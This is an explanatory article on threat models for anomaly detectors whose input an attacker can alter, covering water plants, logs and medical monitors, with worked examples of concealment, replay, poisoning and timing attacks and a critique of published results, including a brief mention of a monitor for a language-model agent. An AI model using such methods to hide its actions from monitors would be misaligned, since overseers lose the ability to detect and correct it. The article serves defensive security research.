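# Anomaly Detectors Whose Input Data an Attacker Can Alter: Setting the Threat Model and Reading the Results

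## What an anomaly detector does and what it means to alter its data

An anomaly detector is a program that learns what normal data look like and raises an alarm when new data differ too much from them. Operators run such programs on water plants, power grids, computer networks, system logs and medical monitors, mostly for practical reasons. A plant produces recordings of normal operation every day, but recordings of attacks are scarce, and collecting more could damage the plant. A detector that learns from normal data alone also needs no list of known attacks, so it may catch a new one.

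All this assumes that the data are genuine. An attacker who can change the data on the way to the detector can make a burst pipe look intact, or an intact one look burst, without touching the detector. How much we can then trust an alarm, or the absence of one, depends on how the detector turns readings into alarms and on where the attacker changes the data.

### From a reading to an alarm

Most detectors for physical processes work in four steps, which *Where Does Detection Fail?* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) describes in general form. A model trained on normal data takes recent readings and predicts or reconstructs the current one. The difference between the model's output and the reading the detector received is the residual. A scoring rule reduces the residuals to a single number, the score. If the score exceeds a set threshold, the detector raises an alarm.

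A common design uses an autoencoder, a neural network whose training task is to reproduce its own input. Its training data are all normal, so it reproduces normal readings closely and abnormal ones poorly. Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, attacked a detector of this kind that earlier researchers had built for water systems. Its score is the mean of the squared residuals. For n sensors with residuals d₁ to dₙ:

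error = (d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²) / n

Squaring removes the sign and makes one large deviation count for more than several small ones. The plain mean treats every sensor alike, although some are noisier than others. Shi and colleagues therefore weight the residuals according to how much each varies, and how they vary together, in normal operation, so that a deviation in a usually steady sensor counts for more than the same deviation in a noisy one.

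The threshold usually comes from normal data too. The designer runs the trained model over normal recordings and sets the threshold at a high percentile of the errors. This method is simple and requires no examples of attacks. The detector that Erba and colleagues attacked uses the 99.5th percentile of the errors on the training data. *PhaseNet++* (2026), a newer detector for industrial plants, uses the 99th percentile of scores on validation data, and *Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors* (Chebolu, Mallick and colleagues, 2026) uses the 95th.

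A hypothetical pumping station has three sensors, which measure motor current, flow and outlet pressure, each on a scale from 0 to 100. In normal operation the three readings rise and fall together. The model has learned only this pattern, and reconstructs each reading as the average of the other two. At one normal moment the readings are 50, 52 and 51. The reconstructions are 51.5, 50.5 and 51, the residuals are −1.5, 1.5 and 0, and the error is (2.25 + 2.25 + 0) / 3 = 1.5. The designer ran the model over 1,000 normal moments and found only five with an error above 12, so set the threshold at 12.

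When a pipe then bursts, flow jumps to 62, pressure drops to 38 and the current stays at 50. The reconstructions are 50 for current, 44 for flow and 56 for pressure, which leaves residuals of 0, 18 and −18 and an error of 216. A flow of 62 and a pressure of 38 may each occur on an ordinary day. Only the combination is unusual, so fixed upper and lower limits on each sensor would have missed it.

An attacker who wants to hide the burst needs write access, which is the ability to change, add or remove some of the values the detector receives without altering the detector itself.

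| Situation | Current | Flow | Pressure | Error | Alarm (threshold 12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 50 | 52 | 51 | 1.5 | No |
| Burst, true readings | 50 | 62 | 38 | 216 | Yes |
| Burst, forged pressure | 50 | 62 | 56 | 54 | Yes |
| Burst, forged flow and pressure | 50 | 51 | 50 | 0.5 | No |

An attacker who can alter only one channel fails, because the two genuine readings still disagree with each other and no single forged value brings the error below 54. With control of both flow and pressure, the attacker succeeds easily, and the forged readings fit the model better than the genuine normal ones did. Erba and colleagues call this a concealment attack, in which the attacker reports normal-looking data while an anomaly is already under way.

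### Recall and false alarms

Recall is the share of anomalous moments that the detector flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of normal moments that it flags. Suppose a test recording from the pumping station holds 1,000 moments, 100 of them during the burst. The burst starts as a small leak, so the errors are low at first. The detector flags 80 of the 100 burst moments and 9 of the 900 normal moments. Recall is 80/100, or 0.80, and the false-alarm rate is 9/900, or 1%.

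If the attacker forges the flow and pressure readings throughout the burst and the detector flags only 4 of the 100 moments, recall falls to 0.04. The false-alarm rate stays at 1% because the attacker did not alter the other 900 moments, so an operator who watches only that rate would see no change.

Real figures are often less comfortable than the invented ones, even with no one tampering. Erba and colleagues measured a recall of 0.60 on BATADAL, a simulated water network, and 0.68 on WADI, a water-distribution testbed in Singapore, with a false-alarm rate of 1% on both. WADI delivers a reading every second, so 1% comes to 864 flagged seconds in a normal day. That is after smoothing: the detector averaged its error over the last 60 seconds to suppress isolated spikes. (Other detectors accumulate residuals over much longer stretches, which bears on how much slow damage an attacker can do.)

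Lowering the threshold raises both recall and false alarms, while raising it gives an attacker more room to avoid detection. Setting the threshold at a percentile of normal data fixes the false-alarm rate only for the data used to compute it. Chebolu and colleagues tested one detector with a threshold that should flag about 5% of normal data, and it flagged 3.18% of new normal data, which is close enough. Shi and colleagues applied their weighted score to the residuals of five published detectors on SWaT, a recording from a water-treatment testbed, and set each threshold at the 99th percentile of normal training data. For four of the five, between 78% and 80% of the *normal* test moments exceeded the threshold; for the fifth, 1.3% did. Normal behaviour, as these models represented it, had shifted between the training and test recordings, though the measurement does not identify the physical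 cause. High recall at such a threshold would be worthless as evidence, so readers need to see the false-alarm rate from the same test data alongside any recall figure.

### The path a reading takes

The data path is everything the data pass through between the event and the detector, such as sensors, links, gateways and stores. At a typical plant, a pressure sensor sends its signal to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that reads sensors and commands pumps and valves. The PLC sends its readings to the plant's supervisory system, known as SCADA, which collects readings from every controller. A database called the historian stores them. The detector takes its input from SCADA or from the historian.

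An attacker can alter the data at any of these points. Near the sensor, the attacker need only falsify the calibration. Chebolu and colleagues model a compromised channel as a gain and a bias, meaning that the attacker multiplies the true signal by one number and adds another; at the pumping station, a bias of 12 turns the burst's pressure of 38 into a normal-looking 50. Further along, Erba and colleagues list rogue devices on the plant network, intercepted links to remote substations and a compromised PLC. MITRE, an American non-profit, keeps a public catalogue of attack techniques. Its *Detection of Spoof Reporting Message* (2025) describes an attack at the end nearest the detector, in which a rogue process on a plant computer sends fabricated value updates or writes historian entries that override what the devices reported. Attackers can also use the wireless links. MITRE's *Unauthorized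 Message* (2026) gives the example of the Maroochy water breach in Australia, in which the attacker used a two-way radio to send false data and instructions to pumping stations and the central computer.

Where on the path the attacker alters the data also determines what else receives the forged value. If the attacker changes the signal before it reaches the PLC, the PLC controls the pump using false information, which changes how the plant behaves. A change in the historian affects the detector that reads from it, while the controllers, and perhaps the operators' live screens, still receive the true value.

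Medical monitoring data takes a shorter path to the detector, but an attacker can alter it on the way there too. *ROAST* (Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) studies a system in which a glucose or heart-rate monitor sends readings to a phone app, which passes them to the cloud. An anomaly detector in the cloud screens the readings, then a neural network predicts the patient's next values, and the app uses those predictions to recommend, for example, an insulin dose. The attacker gains write access between the sensor and the app through a Bluetooth exploit, a weak wireless protocol, insecure middleware or malware on a component in between.

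### Altering data, altering the model, poisoning and evasion

Discussions of attacks on detectors often run these four together. It helps to ask what the attacker touches, and when.

Altering the model means changing the detector's parameters, code or threshold. At the pumping station, an intruder who raises the threshold from 12 to 300 prevents an alarm for the burst, whose error is 216, even though every reading is accurate. Evasion means altering data at the time of use so that the detector raises no alarm, as when an attacker forges the flow and pressure readings during the burst. Poisoning means altering the data from which the detector learns or relearns. An attacker might spend months feeding in moments of slightly high flow and slightly low pressure, until the model treats that combination as normal and the burst produces a small residual. Evasion and poisoning both alter data, and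 neither requires access to the detector's own machine.

Terminology varies slightly between sources. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the standard taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST AI 100-2), distinguishes data poisoning from "model poisoning", in which the attacker controls the model's parameters. Model poisoning falls under altering the model.

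An attacker can use the same access for both evasion and poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues note that operators often retrain industrial detectors on data from the running plant to keep up with drift, so an attacker who can forge current readings may also be altering future training data. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) describes how attack samples among the supposedly normal training data weaken the boundary around normal behaviour, and how small disturbances to normal samples blur the difference between benign and malicious data.

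Studies of altered data normally assume that the attacker cannot tamper with the detector itself. *ConfGuard* (2026), which studies a monitor for maintenance decisions made by a language-model agent, assumes that the attacker can disturb the sensor readings but cannot modify the model, the calibration data or the monitor's code, because a monitor within the attacker's reach protects nothing. This assumption is worth checking at a real site. Erba and colleagues note that a software flaw on the historian, or on the machine that runs the detector, would also let an attacker forge the data, and an intruder on the detector's machine may not need to forge data at all.

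### Why write access is a special difficulty

An anomaly detector's only evidence about the plant is a list of numbers that the attacker can alter. Unlike a smoke alarm, which is in contact with the smoke, it has no direct contact with what it monitors.

Suppose that the pumping station runs normally on Monday. On Tuesday the pipe bursts, and an attacker with write access to all three channels replaces the real readings with Monday's (a replay attack). The detector's output depends only on its input, so it gives Tuesday the same scores as Monday. A larger model or more training data would not change this. A detector that keeps old records could spot an exact repeat, but the attacker can instead generate new readings with the same statistics as Monday's. The detector would then flag forged moments, on average, at its false-alarm rate, which at the pumping station would reduce recall from 0.80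 to 0.01. The defender could raise recall only by accepting an equal increase in the false-alarm rate on ordinary days.

The argument holds only if the attacker controls every channel and forges convincing values. If some channels stay genuine, the forged values have to agree with readings the attacker cannot change. Experiments that limit the attacker's write access measure how much protection this gives.

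Ordinary sensor faults are a poor guide to the effects of an attacker's changes, because faults are not coordinated. Chebolu and colleagues tested two kinds of change, both with the same size limit, on recordings from a hydraulic test rig. Random changes set off the alarm in 95.9% of cases. Changes computed to mislead a downstream prediction while disturbing the residual as little as possible set it off in 49.2% (both figures are medians over five splits of the data).

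People who look at the same data as the detector are only a limited check on it. MITRE's *Manipulation of View* (2020) warns that the process may be in a very different state from the one on the operators' screens, and that operators may then issue commands that cause the failure themselves. In the medical system, the patient can review a flagged reading, and the device can repeat the measurement. But Elnawawy and colleagues observe that a plausible forged value may well satisfy the patient, and if the repeated measurement travels over the same compromised link, the attacker can alter it too.

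### The parts of a threat model

A threat model sets down what the attacker can do, knows and wants. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by stage of learning, goal, capability and knowledge. For an anomaly detector it pays to list the limits on changes separately:

- Access: which values the attacker can read and which they can change. NIST's names include testing data control (for evasion), training data control (for poisoning), model control, source code control and query access, which means submitting inputs and receiving outputs.
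- Knowledge: white-box (full knowledge of the system, including training data and architecture), black-box (little or none, perhaps with query access) or gray-box (anything in between).
- Goal: integrity violation (a missed anomaly or a wrong decision), availability breakdown (a detector nobody can use) or privacy compromise (leaked training data or model details).
- Limits on changes: how far values may move, and which rules of physics, physiology or file format they must still obey.
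- Timing: training stage or deployment stage in NIST's terms, and also when the attack starts and ends.

NIST's two stages are coarse for a physical plant, where an hour of false readings and a month of them can do very different damage. *A Formal Approach to Physics-Based Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems (Extended Version)* (2019) defines each class of attack more exactly, by the devices involved, whether the attacker reads or writes them, and the time slots in which the attack begins and ends. A threat model also needs to specify the attacker's goal, which may not be evasion. *ConfGuard* hands a suspicious case to a human, so an attacker who cannot change the decision can still trigger repeated handovers until the agent does no useful work.

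*ROAST* shows how much a single entry can matter. Its attacker can alter data sent between the sensor and the app, and can read other values from a compromised phone. The attacker tries to cause a misleading prediction or treatment recommendation, such as an unnecessary insulin dose. Forged values must stay physiologically possible, and the attack takes place while the system is in use. In some experiments the attacker has white-box knowledge of the network that predicts glucose, but *ROAST* assumes that the attacker does not know the anomaly detector exists. Compared with training on all patients' data, its method raised the detector's recall by an average of 16.2% in the black-box setting and 3.93% in the white-box setting. These gains were measured against an attacker who was not trying to avoid the detector, so they don't show how well it would work against one who knew about it.

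## Deciding which data the attacker can read and change

"Write access" can mean changing one pressure reading for an hour or rewriting everything the historian receives for a year. A detector that works against the first attacker may be useless against the second. Anyone testing a detector therefore needs a list of the channels the attacker can read and those the attacker can change. The list should also include which component gives the access and when the access begins.

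Suppose an intruder taps the network at the pumping station, and two weeks later takes over the link that carries flow and pressure to SCADA. The list might look like this:

| Data | Read | Change | Through | From |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor current | Yes | No | Network tap | Day 1 |
| Flow | Yes | Overwrite, delay, drop | Tap, then link to SCADA | Read day 1, change day 15 |
| Pressure | Yes | Overwrite, delay, drop | Tap, then link to SCADA | Read day 1, change day 15 |
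| Historian's stored records | No | No | – | – |
| Detector's model and threshold | No | No | – | – |

Each "no" is a claim about the site that someone should check. For instance, the fourth row may be wrong if an engineer's laptop can reach both the plant network and the historian.

### Filling in the list

A PLC can give an attacker several kinds of access. *IstGPT* (2026), which presents a detector for industrial plants, considers a remote attacker who has reached the plant network and an on-site attacker with physical access to field devices. Both look up a value's address in the PLC's symbol table, read the value, add an offset, and keep writing the result back to maintain the offset. The attacker needs to read the symbol table, even though *IstGPT* assumes no detailed knowledge of the site's configuration. The writes also go to the PLC's output area, so they can command equipment as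 well as falsify data.

One channel sometimes needs two rows because an attacker may send different values to different components. *Recovering Process Variables from Industrial Network Traffic via Search-Based Optimization* (2026) constructs attacks from recordings of the SWaT water-treatment testbed. In "control-path deception", the PLC receives a false tank level and acts on it, and the historian records the consequences. In "split-view deception", the PLC receives the false level while the historian stores a harmless-looking one. The second attacker has to control what both components receive, and a detector that reads only the historian would find nothing odd in that channel.

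An attacker may also change when data arrive without changing any values. Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi (2026), in *Out of Sync, Out of Sight*, studied detectors that group network packets into time windows and compute statistics for each window. Their attacker controls only the timing of its own packets. If it sends eight packets in a 10-second window, the last three during the final half-second, delaying those three by half a second moves them into the next window and reduces the count from eight to five. Ennaji and colleagues found that such shifts weakened detection where the malicious traffic had enough packets to redistribute, and hardly affected it elsewhere. They tested classifiers trained to recognise attacks, so the figures don't carry over directly to anomaly detectors, but the dependence on windows does. They also tested a weaker attacker who can delay packets but never send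 them early, like a device in the middle of a link, which a threat model should list separately from an attacker who can reschedule packets.

The list should name the data that the attacker alters directly, which may not be the numbers that enter the model. In the hydraulic recordings that Chebolu and colleagues used, each of 17 channels supplies five figures per cycle: mean, standard deviation, root mean square, minimum and maximum. The detector receives 85 numbers per cycle, but an attacker on one channel can only apply a gain and a bias to the original signal. Chebolu and colleagues recompute all five figures from the altered signal. A test that let the attacker edit the five figures independently would allow combinations that no signal can produce, such as a mean above the maximum.

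### Reading and writing are separate powers

At the pumping station, an attacker hiding the burst by forging flow and pressure has to make them agree with the motor current, so it matters whether the attacker can read the current. An attacker who can see that it is 50 can send matching values and avoid the alarm, as in the earlier example. Without that access, the attacker might send a flow of 60 and a pressure of 61, both normal the day before, when the current was 59. With the current at 50, those values give an error of 55.5, far above the threshold of 12, and trigger the alarm.

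Control engineers made this distinction some time ago. *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries* (2012) separates "disclosure resources", the sensor and actuator data the attacker can read, from "disruption resources", the means of affecting the system. It writes the attack at time k as

aₖ = g(K, Iₖ)

where K is what the attacker knew about the system beforehand, Iₖ is the data available to the attacker at time k, and g is the attacker's strategy. Disruption resources limit where aₖ can enter the system. Disclosure resources limit what the strategy can respond to.

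*When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) similarly presents a model of the attacker for machine learning. Its name, FAIL, stands for features (the inputs the attacker can read), algorithms (what the attacker knows about the learning method), instances (the training examples the attacker holds) and leverage (the inputs the attacker can modify). The readable set is R = {xᵢ : xᵢ is readable} and the leverage is W = {xᵢ : xᵢ is writable}. Neither set has to contain the other. An attacker may be able to read a public vulnerability database but not edit it, or may influence a secret input indirectly without learning its value.

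To assess leverage, Suciu and colleagues ask which features the attacker can modify and what side effects the modifications have. For example, someone who posts tweets to change how often a word appears also changes the number of tweets. They add that inputs the attacker cannot modify may cancel out the effect of the modified ones, as the genuine current did at the pumping station.

### Three attackers on two water networks

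Erba and colleagues measured how much each kind of access was worth against the autoencoder detector described earlier. Their results date from 2020 and the detector from 2018, so the recall figures are history, but few studies vary the attacker's access so systematically. They define three attackers:

- The unconstrained attacker reads and writes every channel, for instance after taking over SCADA.
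- The partially constrained attacker reads everything SCADA receives, perhaps through a passive wiretap, but can write only some channels, such as those of one substation.
- The fully constrained attacker has taken over one substation and can read and write only its channels.

BATADAL, the simulated network, has 43 variables: 7 tank levels, 12 pressures, and 24 flows and on/off states of pumps and a valve. Its data cover 365 days of normal operation and 14 attacks, with a reading every 15 minutes. Some of the original attack data already included manual concealment, so Erba and colleagues simulated the attacks again without it. WADI, the physical testbed, has three PLCs and 103 sensors. The detector used 82 of these sensors, leaving out those in the process that returns water for reuse. The recordings cover 14 days of normal operation and two days containing 15 attacks.

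Erba and colleagues compared three methods of concealment:

- The replay attack sends readings from the same hour on an earlier day. To cover an attack lasting 50 hours, it goes back 72 hours, so that the replayed stretch contains only normal data. It requires no computation and no knowledge of the detector.
- The iterative attack requires a copy of the detector, including its threshold. It finds the sensor with the largest residual, tries other values from that sensor's normal range, keeps the value that lowers the total error most, and repeats. It stops when the error falls below the threshold or when it runs out of attempts.
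- The learned attack uses an autoencoder that the attacker has trained on intercepted normal readings. The attacker feeds in the abnormal readings and sends on the normal-looking output. A correction step rounds on/off states to whole numbers and sets a pump's speed to zero when the pump is off.

The table gives the detector's recall under each attack, so lower figures mean better concealment. Without concealment, recall was 0.60 on BATADAL and 0.68 on WADI.

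| Attacker's access | Replay | Iterative | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| BATADAL: read and write all 43 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| BATADAL: read all, write one controller's | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| BATADAL: read and write one controller's | 0.36 | 0.34 (carried over) | 0.39 |
| WADI: read and write all 82 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| WADI: read all, write one controller's | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| WADI: read and write one controller's | 0.64 | 0.12 (carried over) | 0.45 |

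An attacker who controls every channel has little reason to use anything but replay. It takes little effort, and on BATADAL the detector flagged none of the replayed moments. When the attacker controls only one controller's sensors in WADI, replay lowers recall only from 0.68 to 0.64. The iterative attack on the same channels lowers it to 0.12. Someone who tested only replay would conclude that losing one controller is harmless. Part of the gap comes from the iterative attacker's knowledge of the detector, but the learned attack lowers recall to 0.36 without that knowledge.

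The learned attack is also less effective when the attacker can read fewer channels. When an attacker who can write one controller's channels can no longer read the others, recall rises from 0.34 to 0.39 on BATADAL and from 0.36 to 0.45 on WADI, though it remains about a third below its original level. A defender who encrypts the other channels against eavesdropping can therefore expect recall to rise by roughly these amounts against this attack, but shouldn't expect the attack to fail.

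The two figures marked "carried over" are based on the claim by Erba and colleagues that losing read access makes no difference to replay or to the iterative attack, because neither uses correlations between channels to compute its changes. This is right for replay, since the attacker needs only old recordings of the channels being replaced. But the iterative attack submits a full set of readings to a copy of the detector and examines the residuals, and an attacker confined to one substation doesn't have the other readings. The paper's white-box attacker knows the detector's internal variables, including its current estimate of the plant's state. That might make up for the missing readings, but it would be another form of read access. It is safer to treat 0.12 as the result for an attacker who can read everything.

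### Does replay need 95% of the channels?

Erba and colleagues conclude that replay fails when the attacker controls less than 95% of the channels, and that recall then increases. The pumping station shows how replaying genuine, normal readings can cause alarms. In the first minutes of a leak, the true readings might be 50 for current, 53 for flow and 48 for pressure, which give an error of 9.5 and no alarm. If the attacker replays only yesterday's flow and pressure, 60 and 61, the error rises to 55.5 and the alarm sounds, because those values come from a busier day and don't match the true current of 50. Replaying yesterday's current of 59 as well would bring the error down to 1.5.

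So the mechanism is real, but the 95% figure is another matter. Erba (2023), in *Security Aspects of Anomaly Detection for Cyber-Physical Systems*, gives the full results of the same experiments, from which these are taken:

| BATADAL channels replayed | Recall | WADI channels replayed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | None | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 3 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 10 | 0.65 |
| 25 | 0.94 | 30 | 0.89 |
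| 35 | 0.69 | 60 | 0.70 |
| 40 | 0.25 | 70 | 0.55 |
| 43 (all) | 0 | 82 (all) | 0.07 |

The cut-off is too high near the top of the range. With 40 of BATADAL's 43 channels (93%), replay already reduces recall to 0.25. With 70 of WADI's 82 channels (85%), recall is 0.55, still below the original 0.68. Erba and colleagues also tested replay on 40 BATADAL channels against two other kinds of neural network, and recall fell from 0.63 to 0.26 on one and from 0.67 to 0.32 on the other.

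For the smallest sets of channels, the rule does not hold at all on WADI. Replaying any of the tested sets of ten or fewer channels lowered recall, and replaying three channels, under 4% of the total, lowered it to 0.40. The rule does hold for BATADAL's hand-picked small sets, but not for its one-controller result, where replay reduced recall to 0.36, nearly as far as the two more elaborate attacks did.

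A plausible explanation is that the choice of channels matters more than their number. If a few sensors show most of the anomaly, replacing their readings removes more error than the broken correlations add. Sensors on one controller may also measure neighbouring equipment, so their replayed values agree with one another. The experiments don't isolate either effect, but they support the narrower claim that replaying an intermediate number of channels (15 to 60 in WADI) tends to set off more alarms than leaving the data alone. A defender can't rule out replay just because an attacker controls only a few sensors.

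### Choosing channels by layout or by best case

The figures for two, three or ten channels depend on how Erba and colleagues chose the channels. They first ran the iterative and learned attacks with no limit on which channels they could change, then restricted each attack to the channels it had changed most often. They call this the best case for the attacker. The one-controller figures follow the network's layout, so an attacker who takes over a PLC gets the sensors connected to it, whether or not they are useful for the attack.

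A better attack could reduce recall below the best-case figures, which come from particular methods on particular sets of channels. The replay experiment used the channels that the iterative attack favoured, and a set chosen for replay might reduce recall further. On WADI, the learned attack reduced recall to 0.27 with three channels but only to 0.31 with all 82. An attacker with access to all 82 could have matched the 0.27 by changing the same three channels in the same way and leaving the rest untouched.

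For a real site, layout is the better starting point, since intruders take over devices and links and rarely get to pick individual sensors. Layout also shows how many sensors an attacker can reach through one controller. WADI's three PLCs serve 103 sensors, an average of about 34 each. Under the iterative attack, taking over one controller had about the same effect as altering four hand-picked channels. The figures were 0.12 in both cases on WADI, and 0.34 and 0.35 respectively on BATADAL. Because Erba and colleagues report a single one-controller figure for each network, a site that repeats the test should run it once for every controller and look at the worst result. The best-case method is then useful for finding the few channels whose protection would hinder the attacker most.

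The threat model should also state how long the attacker has been reading data. Erba and colleagues retrained the learned attack on smaller amounts of intercepted data, with every channel writable. On BATADAL, training on 5% of the normal data (about 18 days) instead of all of it raised the detector's recall only from 0.14 to 0.22. For WADI, where 5% is about 16 hours, the paper reports the recall inconsistently, as 0.24 in the main text and 0.50 in an appendix. The samples were also drawn at random, and 16 hours of readings scattered over two weeks cover more operating conditions than 16 continuous hours would. An attacker who has intercepted data for less than a day may therefore do worse than these figures suggest.

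The learned attack worked on detectors it was not designed for. When the attacker could change every BATADAL channel, the attack reduced the recall of the two other neural networks to 0.12 and 0.18. Erba and Tippenhauer later attacked a much wider range of detectors.

### The live trial

Erba and colleagues also ran the detector on the WADI testbed itself, where it read 62 sensors every 10 seconds. They caused five anomalies lasting 1 to 22 minutes. The detector caught four of the five without concealment and none when either the iterative or the learned attack was used to conceal them.

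This is good evidence that an attacker can compute forged readings fast enough. In the earlier tests, the learned attack took about 5 milliseconds per WADI reading. The iterative attack took 0.60 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.41, so it would sometimes have taken longer than the one second between readings, but ten seconds is plenty of time.

The trial is much weaker evidence about access. Only four of the five anomalies could test concealment, because the detector missed the fifth even without it. The attacker could change every channel, which is the easiest case, and the trial included no attack limited to one controller. Erba and colleagues also simulated the changes to sensor values, so the trial didn't show that an intruder could take over the necessary links and keep control of them.

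### Logs that an attacker can only add to

Researchers who build log detectors often assume a different kind of access. A log line records an event on a computer, so the attacker's own actions create lines whether the attacker wants them or not. *NLLog* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that groups log lines into sessions and classifies each session as a whole. It learns from labelled anomalies as well as normal data. In the paper's threat model, the attacker can create lines through ordinary use of the system and can choose the variable parts of a line, such as a file name or an IP address. The attacker cannot disable logging, interfere with the detector, or alter the fixed wording of a message, which is part of the program that writes it.

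An attacker gains little against NLLog by choosing variable values, because NLLog replaces IP addresses, ports and numbers with placeholders before scoring. Adding lines helps the attacker more, because NLLog represents a session by a weighted average of its lines. If 2 lines in 10 are suspicious and all weights are equal, they make up 20% of the average. After the attacker adds 30 routine lines, they make up 5%. NLLog gives rare wording extra weight, which slows this dilution but doesn't prevent it.

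Ndichu and colleagues tested the effect by padding anomalous sessions with benign lines. At 50% padding, recall fell from 100% to 93.5% on logs from a distributed file system, and stayed above 92% on logs from a supercomputer. These losses are small, but the tests stopped at 50%, and an attacker under this threat model could add more padding.

*From Alerts to Intelligence* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents SHIELD, which uses a language model to investigate suspicious stretches of a computer's logs. Sun and colleagues assume that nobody has tampered with the collected logs, though they accept that an advanced attacker might, and they suggest tamper-evident logging as a remedy. Their assumption still allows an attacker to add events, so they injected up to 4,000 fake ones into one recording. SHIELD's correct detections fell from 15 to 14, and its false ones rose from 0 to 3. The change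 was small, but SHIELD had found only 15 of the 47 malicious items before the injection. The fake events also came from an attack designed to mislead detectors that model logs as graphs, whereas SHIELD works mainly on their text. An attack designed for SHIELD might do more damage.

Both assumptions exclude an attacker who edits or deletes the incriminating lines, the equivalent of a concealment attack on a water network. Ndichu and colleagues state that NLLog offers no defence against someone who modifies log contents, inserts fabricated message types or suppresses logging. Yet they also list privilege escalation, meaning gaining higher access rights, among their attacker's goals. An intruder who obtains administrator rights on a computer can often switch off its logging or edit the files stored there, so an assumption that was true when the intrusion began may become false during it. For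 such a machine, the access list needs two rows: "add only" until the attacker gains administrator rights, and "add, change and delete" afterwards, except for lines already sent to a server the attacker doesn't control.

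## Deciding what the attacker knows about the detector

Two attackers with the same write access can do different amounts of damage if only one of them knows how the detector works. At the pumping station, suppose that current and flow are steady at 50 and the attacker reports a pressure that is d units too high. The detector then reconstructs pressure as 50, and current and flow as 50 + d/2 each. The residuals are d, −d/2 and −d/2:

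error = (d² + d²/4 + d²/4) / 3 = d²/2

The threshold is 12, so the alarm sounds once d passes 4.9. An attacker who knows the formula and the threshold can report a pressure 4.8 units too high for months without setting off the alarm. An attacker who knows neither has to guess how large an error will go undetected, and an error of 5 units sets off the alarm.

### Five levels of knowledge

| The attacker | Can compute | A test can show | A test cannot show |
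|---|---|---|---|
| Does not know a detector exists | Changes that serve the main aim, such as a wrong insulin dose | Whether the detector catches attacks that make no effort to avoid it | Anything about an attacker who does make the effort |
| Knows there is one, but no details | Normal-looking data: replayed, frozen or generated | Whether all-purpose disguises work | Whether a tailored disguise would need fewer channels |
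| Can train a surrogate model | Changes that score low on the attacker's own model | Whether those changes also score low on the real detector | Whether a better surrogate would do more harm |
| Can query the detector | Changes refined by the real detector's responses | How many queries and alarms the attack costs | Whether an intruder at a real site could see the responses |
| Has white-box knowledge | Changes that stay just under the real threshold | How badly the detector can fail against the attack tested | How likely anyone is to have that knowledge |

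A result for one level of attacker knowledge doesn't always hold for another. If an attacker who knows nothing about the detector can evade it, a better-informed attacker can use the same method. If the detector catches the best attack possible with full knowledge, it will also catch less-informed attackers with the same access. But a detector that catches careless attacks may miss careful ones, and an ordinary intruder may not be able to repeat a successful white-box attack.

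An attacker may know nothing about the detector but a good deal about the data. Erba describes an attacker's knowledge with four items: the training data D, the sensor channels X, the learning algorithm f and the trained parameters w. Only the white-box attacker knows f and w, but both white-box and black-box attackers may have collected D and X by listening on the network. NIST's black-box attacker can query the model but Erba's cannot, so a threat model should spell out the attacker's level of knowledge.

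With D and X, an attacker can train a surrogate. At the pumping station, a surrogate trained on recorded readings would reveal that the three sensors rise and fall together, but not that the threshold is 12, so a prudent attacker would leave a margin. When a test with a surrogate fails to evade the detector, the surrogate may simply have been a poor copy. (Experiments with surrogates on the hydraulic recordings come later, with the methods for finding changes that the detector cannot see.)

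### Why queries may be unrealistic

An attacker who wants to find the threshold of 4.9 by trial might report a pressure 1 unit too high, then 2, 3, 4 and 5. The fifth report sets off the alarm. If the detector outputs only alarm or no alarm, the attacker can't locate the threshold exactly without crossing it at least once. The attacker also has to learn whether the alarm went off, and the alarm goes to the operators.

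For this reason Erba leaves queries out of the black-box attacker's powers in industrial plants. This is a reasonable default, though Erba did not measure how many alarms querying would cause, and it is weaker in some settings. The autoencoder on WADI flagged about 864 seconds of normal operation a day, so a few alarms from queries would hardly stand out. An attacker who has stolen a copy of the detector can query it elsewhere without causing any alarms. And if the detector runs in the cloud and serves many patients, as in the medical system described earlier, an attacker might enrol as a patient and see which of their own forged readings it flags. Anyone who rules out queries in a threat model should therefore state who sees the alarms, how many false alarms they already receive, and whether the same detector serves anyone else.

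### ROAST: an attacker who does not know about the detector

ROAST is a way of choosing training data for the detector in that medical system. Elnawawy and colleagues started from the observation that patients differ. Some have high glucose so often that a forged high reading looks ordinary, and a detector trained on everyone's data learns a very broad idea of normal. ROAST narrows it in four steps:

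1. Simulate an attack on each patient's data. For glucose, the attacker raises current readings so that the neural network predicts high future ones. Forged values stay between 125 and 499 mg/dL for a fasting patient, and between 180 and 499 after a meal.
2. Score the impact at each moment as the squared difference between the forged and true readings, multiplied by a weight for how strongly that measurement is associated with the predicted outcome.
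3. Sort the patients into two groups by how their scores develop over time, and label the group with the lower median impact "less vulnerable". In the glucose data, 3 of the 12 patients fell into this group.
4. Train the detector on the normal data of the less vulnerable patients, mixed with simulated attacks on those same patients.

Elnawawy and colleagues tested this on glucose data and on two sets of hospital records, one used to predict deaths and the other sepsis. The average recall gains mentioned earlier, 16.2% in the black-box setting and 3.93% in the white-box setting, are relative gains across three detectors on each dataset. The black-box gains varied widely. Recall rose 89.8% for one detector on the mortality data, and if the 16.2% is a plain mean of the nine gains, the other eight averaged about 7%.

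The thresholds call for more caution than the averages do. Elnawawy and colleagues set them for a training set that is half attacks, and kept the same setting for the comparison detectors, which were trained only on normal data. For several of these detectors, that put the threshold at the median training score, so half of the normal training data lay above it. If new readings scored like the training data, such a detector would flag about 144 of the 288 readings that a glucose sensor takes each day at five-minute intervals. Keeping the setting fixed helps isolate the effect of the training data, but the experiment doesn't show what ROAST would add at a threshold with a false-alarm rate that patients could tolerate.

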